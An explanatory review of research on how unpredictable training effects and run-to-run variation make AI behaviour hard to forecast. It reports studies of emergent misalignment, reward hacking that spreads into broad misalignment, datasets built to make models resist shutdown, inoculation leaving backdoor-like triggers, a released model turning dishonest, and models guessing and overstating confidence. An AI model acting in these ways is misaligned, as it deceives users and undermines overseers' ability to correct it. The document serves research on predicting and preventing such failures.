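Developers choose the examples and rewards that shape a model, so they might predict some of its behaviour before there is a model to test. But the argument that prediction gets harder rests partly on the premise that training also produces dispositions nobody chose. For example, the CoinRun agent, a small network trained on one game, learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Since 2025, researchers have found stranger cases in large language models, where training on one narrow subject changes how the model behaves on others.

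### Insecure code, number lists and old bird names

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Researchers call it emergent misalignment when harmful behaviour spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) reports that Betley's team found the effect by accident.

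*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because the code was nearly the same but the apparent reason for writing it was different. The harmful answers therefore can't have come from the code alone.

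The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original study's best-known figure, about 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions its researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported later in 2025, is stranger because the training data contain nothing harmful or even related to what the model learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, which never mention cats. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, which a person could not have guessed from reading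 the lists. The effect occurred in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same parameters.

In late 2025, Betley and colleagues reported an effect they call weird generalisation. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century on other subjects too. This is easier to understand in hindsight, since a writer who uses those names probably lived then, but the developers of a bird quiz would be unlikely to test for it.

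The last case involves reinforcement learning. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score by exploiting how its work is graded instead of doing the task. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which learning to reward hack on harmless tasks led to broad misalignment, and a study that Anthropic published in November 2025 found the same effect in production reinforcement learning. This can happen without anyone writing a bad dataset, because the model can discover the cheating itself and the grader then rewards it.

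### The same data in a different mixture

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a dataset that is harmless by itself can become harmful when combined with others. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. A copy of the model trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

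Their explanation is that each of the 5,000 lists contains both the number task and the name, so either could be the cause of the German. Training tends to link German to the task, so German doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The added lists contain the task without German, which leaves only the name to link it to.

Training on bird names had a similar effect. When the training data contained 600 old names, all requested by "Michael", at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and current bird names raised the figure to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for another small model.

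*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that subliminal learning results from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers could avoid it by using a different training method. The mixture effect seems to be more general. Clarke and colleagues also found it in a small digit classifier when they trained all its parameters. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The network then misread 9.8% of other patched digits as 7s, and adding 9,000 correctly labelled images without patches raised this to 60.5%.

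So a developer who approves each dataset separately could still be surprised by the finished model. These mixtures were designed to have a clear trigger, so they don't show how often ordinary datasets combine this way.

### How well researchers guess

The surprise of the researchers in these studies doesn't show how well other experts would have predicted the results. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, measured this directly. They first built a program that searches for small training sets, of about 150 examples each, that cause a chosen behaviour. Each set must read like normal training data, and AI models that read it must fail to predict the behaviour. The eight behaviours included resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and acting distressed. The search produced 6,575 datasets. One contains everyday questions and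 answers with no sign of distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

Ye and colleagues then showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers and asked them which of the eight behaviours each one caused. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 predictions. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so the table gives two scores.

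| Forecaster | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour the search had aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The researchers did only slightly better than chance. They were right more often when they were more confident, so they had some idea of which cases were hard. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better than the researchers, although part of its lead on the first score came from often answering "resisting shutdown", a behavior that 67% of the datasets caused.

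These results probably make training look less predictable than it usually is, because the datasets came from a search for surprising cases, much as adversarial examples come from a search for errors. For most ordinary data, a forecast that nothing odd will happen may well be right. But the researchers had a list of eight behaviours to choose from, while a developer with a new dataset has no such list and may not think of the behaviour that matters.

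### Forecasting from the training data

Predicting whether a given dataset will cause a given problem at all is a harder test. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, before and after. Forecasters saw the data and a description of the model, and estimated the probability that the misbehaviour would increase by a meaningful amount.

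Leading AI models did badly when simply asked to predict whether a problem would appear. Chen and colleagues found that they scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where the problem appeared than to one where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on Ye's datasets, but there it had to pick the most likely of eight effects, which is easier than judging whether one particular effect will be large enough to count.

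Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into four parts:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour had appeared after other training runs
- how strongly the data push towards it, as judged by an AI model that searches the dataset
- how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind
- how often the model already misbehaved before the training

A simple formula, fitted to past cases, combined these into a probability. Its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score was 0.134. The problem appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The formula was therefore moderately better than using the overall rate alone.

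The test was also fairly demanding, because the researchers fitted the formula on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones and on new datasets. The third part of the formula, the general push towards misbehaviour, accounted for almost all of its predictive power. One weakness is that the study measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When the team used its method to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining data usually chose fewer bad answers, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

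Persona vectors are a way to look for the same problem inside the network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere extract them. They prompt a model to show a trait, such as malice, and also to show its opposite, and record the network's internal activity h each time. The vector for the trait is

v = average of h when the model shows the trait − average of h when it doesn't.

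The product v·h then indicates how strongly the trait is present in any other text the model processes. Developers can use it to monitor a model, and Ye and colleagues list such methods among the ways to screen training data before use. A training example with a high v·h is suspect even if it looks innocent to a reader. But the developer has to name the trait first, so a vector for malice would not have flagged the bird names.

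Developers can also predict in general terms that a model will imitate the AI systems described in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. More text about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, and more text about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Researchers had predicted both effects, which later training weakened but did not remove.

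### Two accounts of why harm spreads

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment by saying that the model already contains something like a malicious character, learned from human writing, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with experiments. It identifies a small set of directions in the network's activity that four unrelated subjects shared before any fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

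Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning on harmful data makes a model adopt an evil character in general. They collected 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully and measured how close each was to the harmful training data in the original model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the closest questions got the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect inverse order) over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models showed almost no such pattern before fine-tuning, and it was also absent when the researchers merely told a model to play an evil character.

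The direction associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code were practically unrelated, and removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more harmful. Presenting the same content in a different format, such as advice rewritten as code, reduced misalignment by about half on average.

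The blocking experiment is good evidence that the shared directions matter because it changed the outcome instead of only measuring it. But if Li and colleagues are right about the differences between datasets, a warning sign learned from one kind of bad data may not work for another. Their result is useful for prediction because developers can calculate the distances from the original model alone, before training. Developers can use it to predict which questions are most at risk, but not whether a new dataset is dangerous. The main correlation also makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is, because it averages groups of up to 20 questions and uses the layer of each network where the pattern was strongest.

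### Changing the instructions during training

The control with the educational request suggests that harmful code affects a model's general behaviour less when there is an innocent reason for it, so developers can supply a reason. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) does this by adding one instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leaving it out when people use the model. The model can then learn to write insecure code when asked, instead of learning to do harm in general. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the method prevents emergent misalignment and weakens subliminal learning. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a reduction from about 20% to about 3% in GPT-4.1-mini.

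*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a related method that uses vectors instead of words. During training, developers use the vectors to push the network's activity towards the unwanted trait, then stop when the model goes into use. Because the push already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the parameters.

After either method, a model can still show the behaviour under certain conditions. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking, with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. These examples alone caused little broad misalignment. When the researchers mixed them with normal examples, the misalignment rate rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under that instruction but didn't change under an ordinary one. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) likens this leftover behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger.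 A developer who tests the model only with ordinary instructions would conclude that the remedy had worked.

A simpler option is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it appeared, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. But this too requires a developer to know what to measure during training.

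### Whether the effect grows with capability

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest comparison of model sizes, using GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two versions completed 240 neutral sentences. Given a sentence about being betrayed by someone they had trusted, the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described threatening the person with a gun.

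The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for a medical dataset. These correlations are the best evidence that the problem grows with scale, but they depend on a few very large models. One of the three models that showed the effect in only one run was an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3.1, just as large but without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Models that behaved better at the start also declined more, whatever their size.

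Other results are mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier comparison of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, although the result was not statistically significant. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, asked them 3,202 questions covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate could misbehave in quite different ways. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied a different kind of drift, in which a model learns repeatedly from its own answers. Across six models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, harmful compliance increased more in larger models, partly because the smallest ones complied more often to begin with and had less room to get worse.

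A model's size may also matter less than its training data. Chen and colleagues found that the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model. Ye and colleagues found their datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of them had the same effect on a model eight times as large. Developers could therefore learn something from a trial on a small model. Such a trial would be less reliable for the cases that matter most, because only 53% of the most surprising datasets affected all five of the other models tested, compared with 84% of the datasets whose effects AI readers had predicted correctly. It would also have missed the effect of the insecure code, which did not affect small models consistently.

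### From constructed cases to released models

A fair objection is that researchers designed most of these datasets to cause bad behaviour, and few companies would train a model on thousands of deliberately insecure programs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) adds that the effect is brittle. Its researchers first found that a few good examples quickly undid the misalignment, then discovered that this was mostly due to differences in answer length. *Position* (2026) questions the measurements. Training a model on unusual but harmless tastes in art and music gave 5.88% misaligned answers on the usual test, and crude humour gave 4.52%, about as much as another team had found with insecure code. Either harmful examples aren't needed to cause misalignment, or the test counts some answers that are only odd as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues got rates near zero from their harmless controls, so at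 least on their test, fine-tuning alone doesn't produce a high rate.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary requests that set off the wrong kind of response in released models. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle. The researchers found such failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and most persisted when they reworded the requests. Because the researchers were looking for these failures, their results don't show how often users run into them.

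Murray and colleagues could not inspect those companies' training data, but the developers of an open model, Tülu 3, have published theirs. Murray's team traced many failures to accidental patterns in that data. For example, if the requests in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code. These shortcuts are like the ones image classifiers learn, and they are much less alarming than a model that recommends violence. Still, they show that models learn things from normal training data that developers never noticed.

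The clearest case in a production model, and a more serious one, is Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, says that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic discovered this after releasing the model, and nothing about the data had marked it as risky. Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which did not show the same misbehaviour in a simulated retail business but earned less because it was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

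## Variation between runs and over long tasks

A trained model with fixed parameters can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next. The program that runs a language model usually picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Developers can make it always pick the most likely word instead, but some variation remains. As Rabanser and colleagues note, computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A different word early in a task can then lead an agent to take different steps later. If such variations add up, longer tasks should be harder to predict.

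### Bias and variance

Suppose a system attempts the same task many times. Write y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, and let p be the share of runs that succeed. The target is 1, so the average squared error is

average of (1 − y)² = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

Here (1 − p)² is the squared bias, which measures how far the average result is from the target, and p(1 − p) is the variance, which measures how much single runs differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error, with both summed over all tasks. The table compares two systems that each succeed 60% of the time.

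| System | Squared error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 60% of runs on every task | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

When results are pass or fail, error-incoherence is the chance that the system would succeed on another attempt at a task it has just failed. That chance is 60% for the system that varies and zero for the one that always fails the same tasks.

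Although the two systems have the same average, a developer can predict the consistent one perfectly after one run of every task. For the other system, even after a thousand runs, the best forecast is still 60% each time, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, the variance of the outcome.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured error-incoherence in language models. They asked whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would appear as bias, or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal consistently, which would appear as variance.

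The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Each model answered every question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples shown before each question.

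For the software problems, the researchers used squared error and counted each automatic check of the code as a pass or a fail. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used the −log p loss, which splits in a similar way. If f is the set of probabilities a model gives in one run and y is the right answer, then

average of −log f(y) = −log f̄(y) + average of D(f̄, f).

Here f̄ is a typical answer, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, and D is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. Squared error gave similar results.

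For every model, error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Models may simply think longer about harder questions, so the researchers split answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent. The same was true of runs with more actions on the same software problem.

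In one of the most extreme cases, Claude Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected switched between the two options in almost every sample. A developer who asked only once would have learned very little about the model's next answer.

### Larger models

Model size had a mixed effect on error-incoherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on all groups of general knowledge questions. Their errors also became more consistent on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed constant or rose, and this trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than size did.

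One possible explanation is that a larger model stops making occasional slips on easy questions, which leaves mainly the mistakes it makes every time. On the hardest questions, a small model may be wrong in nearly every run, while a larger one is sometimes right. When the success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50%, the result of each run becomes less predictable, and its variance rises from about 0.05 to 0.25. The result becomes predictable again if a later model reaches 95%.

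Hägele and colleagues also include a survey in which some people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence. Only 11 people took part, so the survey is weak evidence even about opinions, and it provides little evidence about how AI models behave.

### What a share of the error can show

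Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they will probably fail inconsistently, in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable wrong goal. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a relative measure of incoherence can't support this conclusion. Such a measure would rate a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as extremely incoherent although it makes almost no errors, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything as perfectly coherent.

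The objection is even stronger when applied to predictability. If a system improves from 60% to 90% on every task, its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, so its results are much easier to forecast. But its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9, because its bias falls even faster. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't show that a system has become harder to predict.

One of the researchers replied under RobertM's post that the measure describes what failures look like, not how often they happen. He thought a high share of variance would still be good news, because a model that pursued a goal it wasn't trained for would not pursue the same one in every run.

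That is a reasonable use of the measure, but consistent wrong goals were unlikely to appear in these tests. The tasks had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe there was no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. When such a gap exists, errors can be very consistent, as with the agent that kept running to the right-hand end of its game. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test would also show no bias during testing.

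Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in some games is random. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player picks each move at random a third of the time, so a measure that treats only one move as correct would count about two-thirds of the player's moves as errors.

RobertM also argued that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. The researcher disagreed, citing the survey and an experiment on small artificial models. After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

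*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions that finding too. A short argument may make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long one can lead to any of them. The result might then come mostly from the questions rather than the models. A commenter under RobertM's post similarly thought it obvious that harder tasks bring more random mistakes.

Both points weaken the conclusion about what kind of AI to expect, but they matter less for forecasting. If longer reasoning leads to more varied answers, developers will find those answers harder to predict, whatever the cause. Variance also rose with reasoning length in absolute terms, not only as a share of the error. Larger models generally had less variance on the same questions, though the improvement was much slower on the hardest ones.

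### How variation adds up, and how agents can limit it

Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a long task unless something corrects it. Suppose each step adds a random error with mean zero and variance s² to an agent's work. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the variance after n steps is ns². After 100 steps, the total error is typically about 10s, ten times the typical error from a single step.

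Now suppose the agent notices its deviation at each step and removes a tenth of it. If the variance before a step is v, then afterwards it is

0.9²v + s² = 0.81v + s².

The variance v settles at s²/0.19, or about 5.3s², so the work is typically 2.3s off course whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. Even weak correction can keep a long task predictable, as long as the agent can detect its deviations and undo them.

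In the artificial experiment from the debate about size, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Error-incoherence rose as the steps went on, although it levelled off sooner in the smaller transformers, which got stuck. Larger transformers followed the right path for longer, and bias fell much faster than variance as size increased.

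The researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. RobertM objects that the small transformers missed the target because they lacked ability, not because they were aiming at something else. These transformers always chose the most likely output, so they would have repeated the same path from the same starting point. The experiment therefore measured how end points differed between starting points, which is only indirect evidence of how much repeated runs of a real agent vary.

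Running a model several times and combining the answers, called ensembling, can reduce variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from E runs of o4-mini on the science questions, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias did not change. For a system with a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four runs would reduce the variance to 0.06 and error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27.

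If a system is right in 60% of independent runs, a majority vote over 101 runs is right about 98% of the time. Voting doesn't help a system that fails the same tasks every time. It is also impractical for many agents, because they often can't undo their actions and try again.

A larger reasoning budget also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding about length, because a budget is different from the actual length of an answer. Hägele and colleagues think a larger budget helps models backtrack and correct mistakes, while an unusually long answer to a particular question often means the model is struggling with it. The effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference in consistency between short and long answers.

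Better agents also make fewer mistakes per step. Hägele and colleagues cite research showing that small improvements in single steps make a large difference over long tasks. If every step must go right, cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of 100-step tasks completed from 37% to 90%. A given agent is therefore harder to predict on longer tasks, but a new agent may be more predictable than its predecessor on a task of the same length. Developers may not notice any improvement if they quickly move on to longer tasks.

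### Fifteen agents, tested repeatedly

Rabanser and colleagues measured how such variation has changed over successive generations of agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and range from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

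Each agent attempted every task five times. If p̂ is the share of those runs that succeeded, the agent's outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)².

This measure equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed, so it falls as the variance rises. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. An agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five scores only 0.04 for that task. Five runs are too few for an exact measurement. An agent whose results were coin flips would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five flips can never split evenly and sometimes all land the same way.

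The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time and changed details such as date formats. They measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under these changes by its normal accuracy.

| Dimension | Result |
|---|---|
| Consistency of outcomes | Low for all models, with no dependable improvement in the newest ones |
| Consistency of actions | Agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in varying order |
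| Consistency of cost | Computation varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA |
| Robustness to faults and changed formats | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to rewording | Varied widely, with large drops for several models on GAIA |
| Confidence | Better matched to average success, but not dependably better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Fewer rule violations in recent models, with wrong charges or refunds the most common kind |

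The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's stated confidence. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In an earlier version of the study, with 14 models, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year and reliability by about 0.03, on scales from 0 to 1, according to *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, an article by the software company causaLens.

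These scores probably make progress look somewhat slower than it is. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness tests, so those scores had little room to rise. The consistency score can also fall when an agent gets better. An agent that fails a task every time has a consistency score of 1 on that task. If its successor completes the task in three of five runs, the score drops to 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor.

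This may partly explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that larger models know more ways to approach a task. They do note that some models were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they failed those tasks every time.

Still, the low consistency is a problem for anyone who relies on a single run of an agent. The researchers turned off random word choice where they could, so users with ordinary settings might see even more variation. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent set-up on each, and other set-ups might do better. An earlier summary, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but that range predates a correction to the formula.

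The same summary gives reasons the researchers could be wrong that reliability is lagging behind. If accuracy gets high enough, the pattern of the remaining failures may stop mattering. They think high-stakes uses would require 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They also calculate that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line, but they don't expect it to, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

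A newer test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, measures how often models get questions that should be easy for them right every time. The best model, from a rival company, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The test is too new to show a trend, but the score suggests that the best models are now fairly dependable on simple questions, though still less dependable than people expect a calculator to be.

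### Whether agents can warn of their own failures

Variation between runs would matter less if an agent could report which runs had failed. After each task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate, from 0 to 100, its confidence that it had succeeded.

They scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. If it instead reported 60% for its successes and 50% for its failures, it would be badly calibrated, but a person could find every failure by checking the results below 55%.

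Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Anthropic's. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was even consistently underconfident. But on τ-bench, all the agents were overconfident overall, and the newest Claude models were only modestly better.

Discrimination improved less. It generally got better on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, rejecting the least confident results would have helped about as much as rejecting results at random for most agents. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out their failures. Agents have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but people still can't rely on them to identify which tasks they failed.

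Flaws in the tests caused some of the apparent overconfidence. The agents' confidence matched their results much better on the 26 good airline tasks than on all 50. When a task has a wrong answer key, an agent that solves it correctly is marked wrong, so its justified confidence looks like overconfidence.

All these ratings came from asking the agent, which is the only method available to most customers. Developers can also study the network's internal activity or train a separate model to predict failures, so they may get better warnings than these results suggest.

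### Guessing instead of declining to answer

A model can also warn people by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark called AA-Omniscience to measure this. It asks factual questions from many fields and lets models decline to answer. The main score is

index = % of answers correct − % of answers wrong,

so declining costs nothing and the score can run from −100 to 100. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. A model that always declines when it doesn't know would have a rate of zero.

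Leading models differed enormously in the firm's tests in October and November 2026.

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first has a rate of 59%, so it answers about 24 of the other 40 questions wrongly and declines 16, and about 72% of the answers it gives are right. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives one or two wrong answers, and about 97% of its answers are right. A person who knows nothing about the subject can therefore be fairly sure that an answer from the second model is correct.

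The rate is misleading by itself, because a model can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. On a leaderboard from earlier in the autumn, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, with the lowest rate, 1%. The index avoids this problem by also rewarding correct answers.

The best models have improved a lot on the index. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. On the autumn 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored 44. Some of this improvement came from greater factual knowledge, as the highest accuracy rose from 57% (GPT-5.5, on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard) to 67% (Claude Fable 5.1).

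Newer models do not always guess less. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a personal blog post from June, quotes guessing rates from the benchmark of 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures are comparable with the later ones, OpenAI's newer model guesses less than its predecessor and Anthropic's newer Opus model guesses more. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard at the time, yet it still guessed most of the time when it didn't know the answer. Developers can't assume that a model that knows more will be better at declining to answer, so they need to measure each new model's guessing rate.

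## Forecasts that developers have made and checked

Some developers have recorded forecasts about a model and later compared them with what happened. These records are the most direct evidence of whether forecasting methods are keeping up with the systems. The earliest forecasts were about capability, and newer ones are about how often a model will misbehave.

### Forecasting the loss

A language model's loss falls so smoothly as developers add computing power that they can forecast it before training. If C is the amount of computation used in training, the usual formula is

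L(C) = aCᵇ + c, with b negative.

The constant c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, since even an ideal forecaster can't always know the next word. The remainder, aCᵇ, is a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor whenever C grows by the same factor. If it falls from 1.6 to 0.8 when a developer uses 100 times as much computation, it should fall to 0.4 after another hundredfold increase. Developers can therefore train a series of small models, fit a, b and c to the results, and extend the curve to predict the loss of a larger model before they build it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range.

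OpenAI used the method on GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the forecast was very accurate. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of that computation, OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would do on groups of programming problems. These forecasts were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another task, judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of its outcome, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

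### The dispute over sudden gains

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so forecasting it doesn't tell developers which tasks a model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of apparent examples, including arithmetic.

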